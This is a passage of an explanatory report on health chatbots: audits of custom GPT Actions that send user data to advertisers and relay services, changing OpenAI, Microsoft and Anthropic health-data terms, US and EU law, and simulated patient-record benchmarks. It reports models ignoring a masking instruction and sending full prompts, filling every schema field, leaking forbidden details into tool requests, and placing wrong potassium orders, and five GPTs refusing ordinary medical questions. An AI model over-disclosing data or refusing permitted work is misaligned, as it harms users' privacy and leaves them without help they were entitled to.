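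The 5.8 per cent is probably too low. In a manual check of 625 data items, the software was right 87 per cent of the time, but it erred mostly in one direction. It caught almost 99 per cent of the real problems, while about 13 per cent of the items it flagged were false alarms. If these rates all describe one pool of items, they imply roughly the following for every 1,000:

```text
759 items not properly disclosed:  750 flagged,    9 missed
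241 items properly disclosed:      116 flagged,  125 accepted
```

On these numbers, the software wrongly flagged almost half of the proper disclosures. A single error keeps an Action from counting as fully disclosed, and about half of the Actions collect five or more items. Even if the true share of fully disclosed Actions were three times as high as reported, more than four in five Actions would still not be fully disclosed.

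Schema fields meant for health data are rare in both audits. Medical history accounts for 0.2 per cent of the parameters that Carrillo and colleagues classified, and 0.3 per cent of the GPTs with Actions in the other audit collected health information. These figures understate how much health information could leave the platform, because people also mention their health in ordinary messages. Carrillo and colleagues put 5,083 parameters, or 11.5 per cent, in a category for fields that may take in a whole prompt or conversation. They counted 1,831 GPTs that collect the conversation through such fields, and only 0.5 per cent of these had policies that mentioned it. In the diabetes schema, a search for medical fields would probably find the insulin dose but could miss the notes field, where the model put the blood pressure drug.

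### Advertising and relay services

The clearest health case in the three audits is Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggests recipes and diet plans based on a user's ingredients and dietary preferences. Wu and colleagues held a conversation with it and recorded what its two Actions collected. One Action connected to Spoonacular, a recipe service, and received the ingredients and preferences. The other belonged to Adzedek, an advertising service, and received the user's entire query, including health information that the recipe search did not need.

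The creator had added an Action that requested the whole query, and the model supplied it, so the disclosure required neither prompt injection nor a malfunction. Under Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, sending data to the recipe service is easy to defend because the user wanted a recipe. The advertiser had no part in her diet, and there is little reason to think that someone who mentions a health condition to get a suitable dinner expects an advertising company to receive it. This single documented case shows that such a transfer can happen in a published health-related chatbot, but not how often.

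AdIntelli, another advertising Action, appeared in 3.5 per cent of the GPTs with Actions. It collected the GPT's name and description and keywords about the conversation. A health GPT's name alone could suggest a diagnosis. Wu and colleagues point out that an Action embedded in many GPTs could track a user across them. The operator would need a way to recognise the same person each time. Carrillo and colleagues saw no identifier that would allow this in the few calls they captured, but they could not rule one out for other Actions or sign-in methods.

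Relay services, which receive a call from the chatbot and can pass it on to other services, make it harder to tell where data ends up. Zapier, the best known, appeared in nearly 6 per cent of the GPTs with Actions in the 2024 crawl and advertised "thousands of actions" that a GPT could run through it. Because the schema lists the relay's address, an auditor may not be able to tell from it whether an appointment request went to a calendar, a spreadsheet or a mailing list. The relay's privacy policy is unlikely to help much, because it has to cover every possible use. Carrillo and colleagues found that such policies were broad and generic, with little about what data the service collects, shares or stores in a given case.

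A small minority of GPTs with Actions, like Healthy Chef, combined Actions from different companies in one context window. In both general audits, about a tenth of the GPTs with Actions had more than one, and over half of those connected to different domains, so between 5 and 7 per cent of GPTs with Actions connected to more than one domain. Among the 73 medical GPTs with accessible policies, Ogundoyin and colleagues found seven that listed more than one domain.

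In the other health case from Wu and colleagues, a GPT called *Pneumonia Symptom Inquiry and X-Ray Analysis* required users to upload their X-rays, which it sent only to its own server, encoded as base64 text. OpenAI's rule that Actions cannot send images does not necessarily prevent this, because the request contains only text. The limit of 100,000 characters per request allows a file of about 75 kilobytes, enough for a small or heavily compressed picture. Wu and colleagues may have based this account on the Action's specification and not on an observed upload.

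A user of this chatbot would expect it to send an X-ray to an analysis service. But the service's privacy policy was inaccessible, so the user could not find out whether the creator kept the image, who else might see it, or how to have it deleted. By contrast, Healthy Chef's advertising Action should not have received the health details, whatever its policy contained.

### What a schema cannot show

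A schema lists what a chatbot may send, but an optional parameter can stay empty for every user, and an open text field can carry details that its creator never wanted. The schema also does not show what the recipient does with the data. Two services could receive the same birth date through identical schemas, and one could delete it while the other sold it. Carrillo and colleagues did not study retention, later use or tracking by cookie.

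To see some real calls, the researchers built three small servers that printed whatever reached them. Each server stood in for the service behind an Action from their dataset. They then chatted with the connected GPTs using prepared inputs.

| Test | What the schema asked for | What the server received |
|---|---|---|
| Weather service | A location | The location exactly as the user typed it, or no location if the user gave none |
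| Conversation field | The user's original text, with sensitive details such as names masked | The full prompt, with nothing masked |
| CV builder | Contact details, salary, past jobs, job title, a CV and more | Everything the model could extract from the prompt, with empty values for the rest |

The weather result is mildly reassuring because the platform did not add a location inferred from the user's IP address, so the service received only what the user had typed. The platform also sent no conversation text when a schema had no field for it. The data a service receives therefore depends mainly on the fields in its schema and what the user has written.

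The conversation test is more worrying for health chatbots. It used a masking instruction copied from a real Action, whose creator wanted users' requests to improve the service and asked for sensitive details to be replaced with asterisks. The creator seems to have assumed that the model or the platform would do the masking, but the instruction was only text in a parameter description, and the model did not follow it. If someone gave their name and mentioned an HIV test to a chatbot built this way, both would be sent to the creator's server.

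These three tests show that over-collection can happen in real calls, but they are too few to give a rate, and none concerned health. A newer model might follow the masking instruction more often and be more selective about which fields it fills, although a model that prioritizes making a tool work might fill in more of them.

Researchers have audited ordinary chatbots more thoroughly because they can record the traffic that leaves a user's browser. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compared the privacy policies of 20 chatbots with observed data flows to third parties. Eight policies described categories of recipients or purposes but did not name the companies that appeared in the traffic. The policies of Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark named some third parties but left out Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that received readable conversation text.

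The same method would miss most of what an Action does, because ChatGPT calls the outside service from its own servers and the request doesn't pass through the user's browser. To see a request, an outsider has to run the receiving server, as Carrillo and colleagues did, or get help from OpenAI or the recipient.

Researchers who can obtain an outside service's code can learn more than they could from its schema alone. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) examined 10,655 MCP servers, the programs through which ChatGPT's newer plugins reach outside systems. The researchers looked for paths in the code from sensitive data to places where it could leak. They found privacy-related information in 62.5 per cent of the servers and a risk of leakage in 12.4 per cent. The study is not specific to health, and a risky path in the code does not mean that data has leaked, but the findings suggest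 that moving from Actions to plugins will not by itself solve the privacy problem.

### Accuracy, ratings and professional titles

Ogundoyin and colleagues also tested the accuracy of 1,500 medical GPTs: the 1,000 most used, 250 from the middle of the ranking and 250 from the bottom. They took questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They gave each GPT a patient description with a diagnostic question, and asked each question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy, completeness, consistency with the question, reliability of citations and soundness of inference.

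The average grade was 0.92, and a quarter of the GPTs scored 0.8 or lower. Human reviewers checked the results for 300 GPTs and agreed with the automated scoring more than 90 per cent of the time. Five GPTs got zero, the lowest possible score, because they declined to give medical advice, although a refusal would be the safest answer for some users.

These results can't show that Actions make answers worse, because the paper doesn't compare GPTs with and without them. An examination question also includes all the patient facts needed to answer it. A chatbot connected to a glucose sensor or a record system would have no reason to request data from either, so the test could not detect data from the wrong patient, an outdated reading or a bad reply from the service.

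Splitting the existing results by whether a GPT had an Action would help only a little. If Actions were as common in the sample as among all 6,233 GPTs, about 41 of the 1,500 had one. In a group that small, the share of low scorers would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A useful comparison would also need questions that GPTs cannot answer without outside data.

The researchers also found no sign that users favour the more accurate GPTs. Among the 1,000 most used, the correlation between a GPT's accuracy grade and its number of conversations was −0.03. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none.) The correlations for three further measures, covering the wording and stability of the answers, were equally close to zero. Correlations with positive and negative reviews ranged from −0.04 to 0.07. People choosing a medical GPT therefore can't judge its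 accuracy by its popularity or reviews.

Ogundoyin and colleagues go further and infer that users rarely recognise clinical errors. That may be true, but the correlations are not strong evidence for it. The number of positive reviews correlated almost perfectly with the number of conversations (0.9999), which suggests that the figures mostly reflect how many people left a review. The accuracy grade is also a rough measure here, because it is based on examination material that few reviewers would have asked about. A GPT could do badly on a diagnostic puzzle and still explain a leaflet well. To find out whether users notice errors, researchers would have to show them answers with known errors and record what they do.

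Names and descriptions may also mislead users about what a chatbot can do. Chu, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI’s healthcare professional role creep*, searched the store in September 2024 and found 1,055 health GPTs with more than 360,000 conversations in total. Of these GPTs, 624 had a professional title such as therapist, doctor or nurse in their name or description. One GPT with "Therapist" and "Psychologist" in its name accounted for about 55 per cent of the conversations, though its name and description also stated that it did not offer medical therapy.

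None of the 1,055 GPTs appeared in the medical device listings of the United States, the European Union or Australia. Chu and colleagues note that many would not need approval, such as those that only provide general information. They did not test the GPTs' capabilities or accuracy, and they did not report separately on those with Actions. A professional title could still matter more in a chatbot with an Action, because people may tell a "doctor" things they would not type into a search box, and the Action can send that information to an outside service. No study has tested this. The researchers propose that creators drop professional titles and use "information" in the names of tools for the public and "assistant" in those for clinicians.

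### Remedies that the researchers propose

Ogundoyin and colleagues want OpenAI to check the privacy policy when a creator submits a GPT, reject invalid policies, and show users a privacy score. Software would do most of the checking, and people would review the difficult cases. Checks at submission would probably have caught many of the 35 unreadable policies. They also recommend routine audits, which would be needed because links break after publication. Checking policies would not have stopped Healthy Chef from sending health details to an advertiser if the advertiser's policy was valid.

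Wu and colleagues suggest that the language model that helps people build a GPT could also draft its privacy policy. Using the schema, it could list each type of data the chatbot may send, but the creator would still need to supply details of storage and resale. The researchers also propose isolating Actions from one another, so that an advertising Action could not read the data meant for a recipe service. This would protect data that reaches the chatbot through another Action, such as a laboratory result. On its own, isolation would do less about a schema that openly lists the user's whole query as data to send, as Adzedek's did.

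The most practical proposal may be schema linting, which Carrillo and colleagues recommend. A linter is a program that inspects code and warns about likely mistakes, and here it would warn a creator whose parameters are too broad. The aim is data minimisation, the principle that a service should collect only what it needs for the task. In the CV test the model tried to fill every field it was offered, so removing a field is a more dependable safeguard than asking the model to be discreet. The creator of the diabetes chatbot could replace the open notes field with a narrow one:

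```yaml
- name: warning_signs_hidden
  in: query
  required: false
  description: Whether a medicine may hide the signs of low glucose
  schema:
    type: boolean
```

With a narrower field, the service could adjust its advice without receiving the drug's name, and the model would have no field for an unrelated diagnosis. The answer would still be health information, and the model would have to classify drugs such as beta blockers correctly. The service would also miss relevant details that the creator did not think to request. For example, if a user who takes insulin mentions that she has been vomiting since lunch, the service should receive that information because she may not have absorbed the food her insulin was meant to cover. A linter that checks only for excess fields would not detect this omission, so a clinician should probably help decide which fields to keep.

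Carrillo and colleagues also propose letting users preview and edit the data in a call before it is sent. An editable preview would handle the vomiting example better than a fixed schema could, because the user could keep that detail and delete the name of a drug. It would also have let Healthy Chef's users see that an advertising company was about to receive their query. The preview helps only if people read it, and it helps less if a chatbot makes several calls for each question.

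These proposals should also work fairly well for plugins, whose tools have input schemas that a linter could inspect and a preview could display. They would not make it easier to check whether a recipient keeps or resells the data, because an auditor needs access to the recipient's systems, or at least its records, to find that out.

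## What platform terms and the law say about connected health data

Since outsiders can rarely check what a company does with health data, users have to rely on what it promises and what the law requires. OpenAI substantially changed its promises about connected health data during 2026. Legal protection, at least in the United States, depends mostly on who holds the data. A laboratory result can therefore come under weaker protections when a patient moves it from a hospital to a chatbot.

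### How OpenAI's terms changed during 2026

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January, kept health conversations, files and memories in a separate space. ChatGPT could bring details from a person's other chats into that space, but health information could not flow back out. OpenAI also promised not to train its foundation models on conversations held there. Inside the space, ChatGPT could consult connected records without asking each time. But outside apps were off by default, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, and a user who had already connected one to ordinary ChatGPT had to give permission again.

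In July, OpenAI replaced the separate space with two other safeguards. ChatGPT would ask by default before using connected records or Apple Health data, and the user could approve a single use or all future uses. OpenAI also said it would not train on conversations that used this data, regardless of the user's general training setting in ChatGPT.

Both safeguards have since weakened. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, the company still does not train on data synced from connected accounts. But depending on the user's settings, it may use conversations that refer to this data, and content derived from it, to improve its models. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, lists "Allow low-risk actions" as the default permission.

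| | January | July | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected data | The separate Health space | Any conversation | Any conversation |
| Default permission | Automatic use inside the space | Ask first | Allow low-risk actions |
| Training on synced data | No | No | No |
| Training on conversations that use it | No | No, whatever the settings | Depends on the settings |
| Memories from health conversations | Kept inside the space | Available to other chats | Available to other chats |

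The distinction between synced data and conversations protects users less than it sounds. Suppose someone's hospital record contains an HbA1c result of 7.9 per cent. The synced record stays out of training, but if she asks ChatGPT what the result means, the reply will probably repeat the number and relate it to her medicines, and OpenAI may train on that exchange. She can prevent this by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in her settings. The setting is on by default on consumer plans, so people who never open that menu are likely to be included.

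The notice has no separate rule for conversations under the July terms. Someone who discussed a diagnosis in August, relying on the promise that her settings made no difference, can't tell from the notice whether OpenAI may now use that conversation. OpenAI says it may email or notify users about material changes, but doesn't commit to doing so.

The new permission is also harder to interpret than the old one. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. It lists sharing sensitive health information as an example of an action that may need more review, but does not state whether reading a user's own laboratory results is low-risk. Reading them probably is, because the menu places the new permission after "Allow read actions", which already lets ChatGPT read without asking.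 A user who wants the July behaviour back can choose "Always ask".

ChatGPT can also now send unrequested updates, for instance when a new record arrives or it detects a trend in wearable data. The July launch was for adults, but the current help page describes controls for parents of teenagers with linked accounts. A parent can turn Health off, which disconnects it and deletes the synced data but leaves the teenager's existing chats.

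### What remains after a user disconnects

A person's laboratory result can end up in at least three places inside ChatGPT: the synced copy of her record, the conversations about it, and any memory ChatGPT made from those conversations. When she disconnects the account, OpenAI promises to delete the synced copy within 30 days. The conversations remain until she deletes them. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced data, but it can create one from a chat about that data, and she may have to delete that memory too.

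OpenAI told users of the January product that deleting a chat would not delete the connected record. To remove everything, a user has to disconnect the source, delete the relevant conversations and check the saved memories. People who want to leave less data behind can use Temporary Chat, which creates no memories, or a project whose memories stay inside it.

ChatGPT cannot change a hospital's records or write to Apple Health or Health Connect, Android's equivalent. This rules out some serious mistakes, such as deleting an allergy from a hospital chart. But it can edit the list of conditions, medicines and family history it keeps for each user. If a user says she has stopped taking metformin, ChatGPT can mark the drug as no longer current while her hospital's list still includes it. Her doctor won't learn of the change unless she mentions it, and if ChatGPT misunderstood her, its later answers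 may rely on the wrong list.

Although ChatGPT is banned from writing to health records, it can still send health data elsewhere through another plugin. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to send a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. OpenAI says additional safeguards check that the sharing matches the user's request before any data is sent, and that ChatGPT may ask for confirmation. The company tests these safeguards by having people try to defeat them, but neither its launch announcement nor its help page gives the results. Those results would be useful because Dong and colleagues found that models can put forbidden details into requests even when the tool itself is permitted.

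Users can see the default permission in their account settings, but they cannot check whether OpenAI deletes a synced record by the thirtieth day or keeps it out of a training set. Even if a record is not used for training, people may read it. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, a limited number of authorised staff can access content, and the company may send selected portions to service providers for labelling and safety work. The health notice lists other possible disclosures, including to comply with the law and in connection with a business transaction. OpenAI says that it does not sell users' personal data.

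### Custom GPTs have different terms

The health notice covers data that reaches ChatGPT through the Health plugin, so it would not cover the glucose readings in the diabetes example, which arrive through an Action. OpenAI's general privacy policy applies to the conversation, and the sensor company's terms apply to any data the Action sends to that company.

OpenAI's main requirement for creators is that every public GPT with an Action link to a valid privacy policy. "Public" includes GPTs shared by link and those in the store. The audits of the store found that many of these GPTs had no readable policy, and even a clear policy could let the sensor company keep records of insulin doses indefinitely.

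OpenAI says only that users "may be asked" to approve an Action before it runs. For Actions that use OAuth, users can review and manage their connected accounts. Disconnecting a sensor account should stop later calls, but it does not oblige the sensor company to delete the data it received from earlier ones. The user would have to request deletion from that company, under its policy or any law that gives them that right.

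The 30-day deletion promise and the extra checks on outgoing health data therefore apply to OpenAI's own health product. Someone who enters the same information into a custom GPT with "health" in its name can't assume they have these protections.

### How Microsoft's and Anthropic's terms compare

Microsoft has kept the separation that OpenAI abandoned. *About Copilot Health* describes a preview for adult Microsoft 365 subscribers in the United States, with a dedicated space whose conversations are not shared with the ordinary Copilot chatbot. Microsoft says it does not train AI models on any information people share there, and it lists no setting that would change this. Its terms on training are therefore closer to OpenAI's January terms than to OpenAI's current ones.

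Microsoft says that Copilot Health consults health records and wearable data when it needs them and does not store them, whereas Health in ChatGPT keeps a synced copy. Microsoft therefore has less to delete when someone disconnects a source. But Copilot Health stores conversations for 18 months by default, and these may quote data from those sources. Disconnecting a source doesn't remove what the user has already discussed. Users can delete individual conversations or use one control to delete all their health data, including their conversations, health profile and connections.

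Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, spreads its terms over several documents, so they are harder to compare. Its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* lets it use health data "in an aggregated form" to develop, test and improve its services. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports in *Health Care Without the Hospital* that Anthropic has said it does not train models on health data. Both statements can be true, since a company could count how often people ask about sleep without training a model on their answers, but the policy doesn't define the limits of aggregated improvement. Anthropic is more restrictive than OpenAI on memory. According to its *Use Claude with iOS apps*, it designed the feature to keep Claude from using sensitive health information in later conversations.

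All three companies disclaim some responsibility for what happens outside their own systems. In its listing for HealthEx, a service that brings medical records into Claude, Anthropic warns that it does not control which tools a connector's developer offers and cannot verify that they will work as intended or stay the same. OpenAI similarly states that it neither audits nor controls the services behind Actions.

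### Following one laboratory result

Return to the HbA1c result of 7.9 per cent. The patient connects her hospital account to ChatGPT and asks for a week of dinners that suit her blood sugar. ChatGPT sends the result to a fictional meal-planning service and gets recipes back. In the United States, the rules change at almost every step:

| Who holds the result | How they got it | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
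| The hospital | It ran the test | Federal health privacy law (HIPAA) |
| A vendor working for the hospital | The hospital shared it under contract | HIPAA and the business associate agreement |
| Consumer ChatGPT | The patient connected her account | OpenAI's terms, consumer protection law, some state laws |
| The meal-planning service | ChatGPT sent it | The service's terms, consumer protection law, some state laws |

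HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main federal law on the privacy of medical records. It binds only healthcare providers, health plans, claims clearinghouses and their contractors, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. A pharmacy must protect its list of a customer's prescriptions under HIPAA, but an app she used to find a discount on those drugs may hold the same list with no such duty.

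If the hospital itself wants to use a chatbot, it can extend HIPAA's rules to the vendor through a business associate agreement, a contract that binds a company handling patient data on the hospital's behalf. OpenAI offers this agreement with ChatGPT for Healthcare but not with the consumer product, Health in ChatGPT. If a doctor pastes the HbA1c result and the patient's name into a personal account, no such agreement covers that data, even though the two products may use the same model. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Health Preview Raises Privacy and HIPAA Questions* (2026) similarly advises IT managers to treat Microsoft's preview as a consumer product, not a clinical system.

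Patients may share their health records in ways their doctors should not, because HIPAA gives people a right to their own records. In November 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a final rule that will make this right easier to use. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule makes transfers to personal health apps free and gives providers 15 days to answer a request for records. The previous limit was 30 days. According to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), the rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, and organisations have until 19 July to comply.

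The law limits what patients can tell a hospital to send. HHS explains in its *Important Notice Regarding Individuals' Right of Access to Health Records* that a federal court in 2020 struck down the part of an earlier rule on sending records to third parties that went beyond copies of electronic health records. The HbA1c result is almost certainly in an electronic record, so the ruling shouldn't affect it. It might affect an old paper chart, though the patient could still get her own copy and upload it.

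Health records often pass through another company before they reach the chatbot. OpenAI used b.well, a health data network, for its January product, while Microsoft and Anthropic use HealthEx. HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026) describes HealthEx as collecting records from more than 50,000 provider organisations and giving Claude only the portion it needs. HIPAA probably covers such an intermediary as a business associate if it acts for the hospital, but probably not if it acts for the patient or the chatbot company. In the latter case, HIPAA protection may end before the records reach the chatbot.

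OpenAI says HIPAA does not apply to the result once it is in consumer ChatGPT, and Microsoft says much the same of Copilot Health. The hospital's copy remains protected under HIPAA. There is a third copy once the meal-planning service receives the result. If ChatGPT had instead sent the result to another hospital to book an appointment, that hospital would have to protect its copy under HIPAA, but the copy in ChatGPT would still not be covered.

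### What the GoodRx case means for chatbots

Companies that HIPAA doesn't cover still have legal duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. In 2023 it penalised GoodRx, a company that helps people find discounts on medicines, for sharing information about users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google despite promising not to. GoodRx paid $1.5 million. The Petrie-Flom Center points out that HIPAA played no part in the case because it had never applied to GoodRx.

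The penalty was based on the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule. The 2009 rule requires certain companies outside HIPAA that hold personal health records to notify people of a breach. The FTC treated GoodRx's own unauthorised disclosures as breaches that it should have reported. In 2024 the commission amended the rule to make clear that it covers many health apps.

The nearest parallel to GoodRx in the audits is Healthy Chef, the recipe GPT that passed users' health details to an advertising service. But GoodRx made an explicit promise and ran its own app, while Healthy Chef's creator built a chatbot on someone else's platform. It is also unclear whether one person's custom GPT would count as a personal health record, a term the FTC designed for products that can draw information from more than one source. OpenAI's Health product, which combines hospital records and wearable readings,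 looks much more like one.

The GoodRx case also shows that a written promise can matter even when a company breaks it, because the promise gave the FTC grounds to act. A promise helps users less when the company rewrites its terms before doing something new. If OpenAI had trained on users' health conversations in August, it would have contradicted its own announcement. Under the November notice, it can train on new conversations without breaking its terms when the user's settings allow it.

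### State and European law

Some American states have gone further than federal law. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, was written for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. A company generally needs a person's consent to collect or share this data, unless doing so is necessary to provide something they asked for, and it needs their signed authorisation to sell the data. Nevada has a similar law. OpenAI names both laws in its health notice and accepts that they may cover some of the information people provide.

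Under Washington's test, the meal plan differs from an advertisement because the service arguably needs the HbA1c result to choose the suitable dinners the patient requested. An advertising company would have no such justification for receiving it and would probably need her separate consent. The test is close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. However, it protects the patient only if she has a sufficient connection to Washington, and she would have to discover the transfer before she could complain about it.

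New York may join these states. The ACLU's campaign page *Protect New Yorkers' Private Health Information* urges Governor Kathy Hochul to sign a health privacy bill that the state legislature has passed.

European law protects health data whatever kind of organisation holds it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, puts health data in a special category that organisations may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or the provision of healthcare. If a hospital, a chatbot company and a meal-planning service each decided how to use a patient's health data, each would need its own lawful basis, even if the patient had moved the data herself.

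OpenAI has largely avoided this question for its own health product. The January version was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and the current version is available only in the United States. Custom GPTs have no such general limit. If a creator in Ohio builds a diabetes chatbot that attracts users in Germany, both the creator and the company whose API the Action calls may have obligations under the GDPR. A single tap on an approval prompt would probably not count as explicit consent if the prompt left out who would receive the data and why.

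### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Privacy law governs the movement of the HbA1c result, while medical device law determines whether the software that interprets it needs a regulator's approval or certification. In both the United States and Europe, this depends heavily on the software's intended purpose. OpenAI says Health supports medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and Microsoft uses a nearly identical disclaimer. Anthropic states that its product is not a medical device.

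Regulators take such statements into account, but they can also consider how a company advertises its product and what the product does. A chatbot that explains what HbA1c measures is far from being a medical device. The diabetes chatbot is closer, because it advises a particular user on what to eat before a walk. If its creator added an Action that calculated insulin doses, a disclaimer would probably not keep it outside device law.

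The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must serve health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. Software that calls external services may not qualify either, because a doctor who cannot see what a service returned may be unable to review the basis for the answer. The Food and Drug Administration interprets these limits through guidance, which it can revise without a new statute.

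The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk and imposes duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from August 2027, a year later than for most other high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed postponing both dates in November 2025, so developers cannot safely rely on the 2024 timetable.

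### The proposed federal privacy law

The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S. 3097, would narrow the privacy gap between hospitals and consumer apps in the United States. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced it in November 2025, and the committee approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026. The last entry in IFEBP's *S 3097*, a record of the bill's progress, is its placement on the Senate's calendar on 4 August. Neither chamber has passed it. If it is not enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters would have to introduce it again.

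The bill would require HHS to write privacy, security and breach rules for companies that HIPAA does not cover. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), the rewritten version would stop these companies from collecting or keeping more health information than is reasonably necessary, with some exceptions. They would also need the person's written, revocable authorisation to sell, license, transfer or market the information.

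Read literally, "transfer" could include the request that sends the HbA1c result to the meal-planning service. HHS would then have to decide whether an approval prompt in ChatGPT counts as written authorisation, and whether one approval can cover later calls. A strict answer would make "Allow low-risk actions" hard to use for outgoing health data, while a lenient one would change little.

The rewritten bill would also require binding rules on how much health data companies may use to train, validate and operate AI models. The original bill called only for guidance on the subject. Because the rules would cover operating a model as well as training it, they could limit what a chatbot sends through Actions while answering a question. For example, they might forbid an open notes field where a yes-or-no field would do.

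But the committee also removed a useful notice requirement. The Senate HELP Committee's bill summary, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, describes a duty to tell people that HIPAA will no longer protect the records they are moving and to explain how the recipient might disclose them. Alston & Bird report that the rewritten bill omits this duty. Budhraja (2026), writing for a company that sells health data software, agrees and adds that it was the only duty that would have applied to health apps without further action by a regulator.

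HHS would have 18 months after enactment to issue its rules, so even if the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the rules might not arrive until the middle of 2028. In June, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* on a narrower proposal to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. It would not directly stop companies from using such data themselves.

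### The dispute over consumer health products

Privacy advocates object that people who use consumer products give up legal protection in exchange for a company's promises. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, made this argument the day after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), she calls the loss of HIPAA protection dangerous and warns that OpenAI can change its terms at any time.

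Her claim that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises slightly overstates the case, because the FTC's powers and laws in Washington and Nevada also constrain the company. But her warning about changing terms has held up well. Within a year, OpenAI removed the separate space and then the guarantee that health conversations would stay out of training. Each change had a practical reason, and users can still opt out. But users who connected their records in July are now under different terms from those they accepted, unless they noticed the change and adjusted their settings.

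The companies reply that patients should hold their own records and get more from them when software can read them. Amol Avasare, a product lead at Anthropic, told Fortune (*Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*, 2026) that people could ask what to raise with their doctor or how a number had changed, and get answers based on their own history. OpenAI's July announcement quotes a user named Blake, who has several overlapping conditions and used ChatGPT to turn scattered notes into a timeline for a physical therapist. OpenAI chose the testimonial, so it can't show how often people benefit, but patients with several conditions do often have records at several hospitals, and no one else may be putting them together.

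Supporters of easier access include Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA. She is "convinced" that the new rule will improve data sharing and care coordination (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). Kristen Valdes, the founder of b.well, and Lisa Bari also welcomed the rule (Health Data Management, 2026, *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps*). They want simpler identity checks and records that AI can use. Valdes has a commercial interest, since b.well makes money by moving such records, but patients who have waited weeks for a hospital to send a file may well agree with her.

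The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the law can let patients obtain and share their records while limiting what recipients may do with them. European law already does both, at least on paper, and S. 3097 would move the United States in that direction. It is harder to agree on what to do in the meantime. Delaying transfers until the law improves would leave people like Blake to assemble their own histories. The new HHS rule instead makes it quicker and cheaper for patients to send their records to apps before Congress has decided what duties those apps have to them.

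## How accurately models work with patient records in tests

Faster access to records helps patients only if the chatbot can find the right entries and read them correctly. Researchers mostly test this in simulated record systems, where they know the correct answers and a mistaken order cannot reach a patient. These tests give a model tools for searching or changing a patient's chart, which is much like giving it an Action. None of the tests described here used a custom GPT, however, so their results apply to Actions-enabled health chatbots only by inference.

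### How a simulated record system works

MedAgentBench, published in 2025, was an early test of how well models work with patient records. Two internal-medicine physicians wrote its 300 tasks, and its records cover five years of laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses and orders for 100 de-identified patients, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models. A server holds the records in FHIR format. The model receives a task, sends requests to the server, and must finish within eight rounds. A grading program checks its answer and any orders. Five of the ten types of task can involve an order, and the others only require looking something up.

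One ordering task asks the model to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, to order a replacement dose and a repeat test for the next morning. The instructions define "low" as below 3.5 mEq/L and set the dose at 10 mEq for every 0.1 below that. For an invented patient with a potassium level of 3.2, a correct run would look roughly like this:

```text
GET   Observation?patient=P-104&code=K     reply: 3.2 mEq/L
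      (3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 0.1 × 10 = 30 mEq
POST  MedicationRequest                    oral potassium, 30 mEq
POST  ServiceRequest                       potassium test, tomorrow 08:00
```

In these tests, a model places an order with a POST request, which adds an entry to the record. *MedAgentBench v2*, by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, describes a model that ordered a repeat potassium test even when it should have ordered nothing, as with a level of 4.1. The model took "pair this order with" as a separate instruction, and Chen and colleagues concede that a person might misread the wording too. In other attempts the model ordered potassium itself whatever the level, which is more dangerous because too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

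The MedAgentBench benchmark checks that an order is valid JSON, returns a success message to the model, and grades the transcript, without ever carrying out the order. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent the same order to two addresses on the benchmark's own server. One address created the order and the other rejected it, but the benchmark would have reported success for both, giving a model no sign that it should retry the rejected order. None of the 251 passing runs in their study used an address that the server would reject, so the flaw did not inflate their scores.

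Newer test systems do carry out the orders. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate record server for each task and inspects what the model changed. *FHIR-AgentEval*, whose 43 tasks include managing appointments, also uses a server that accepts changes.

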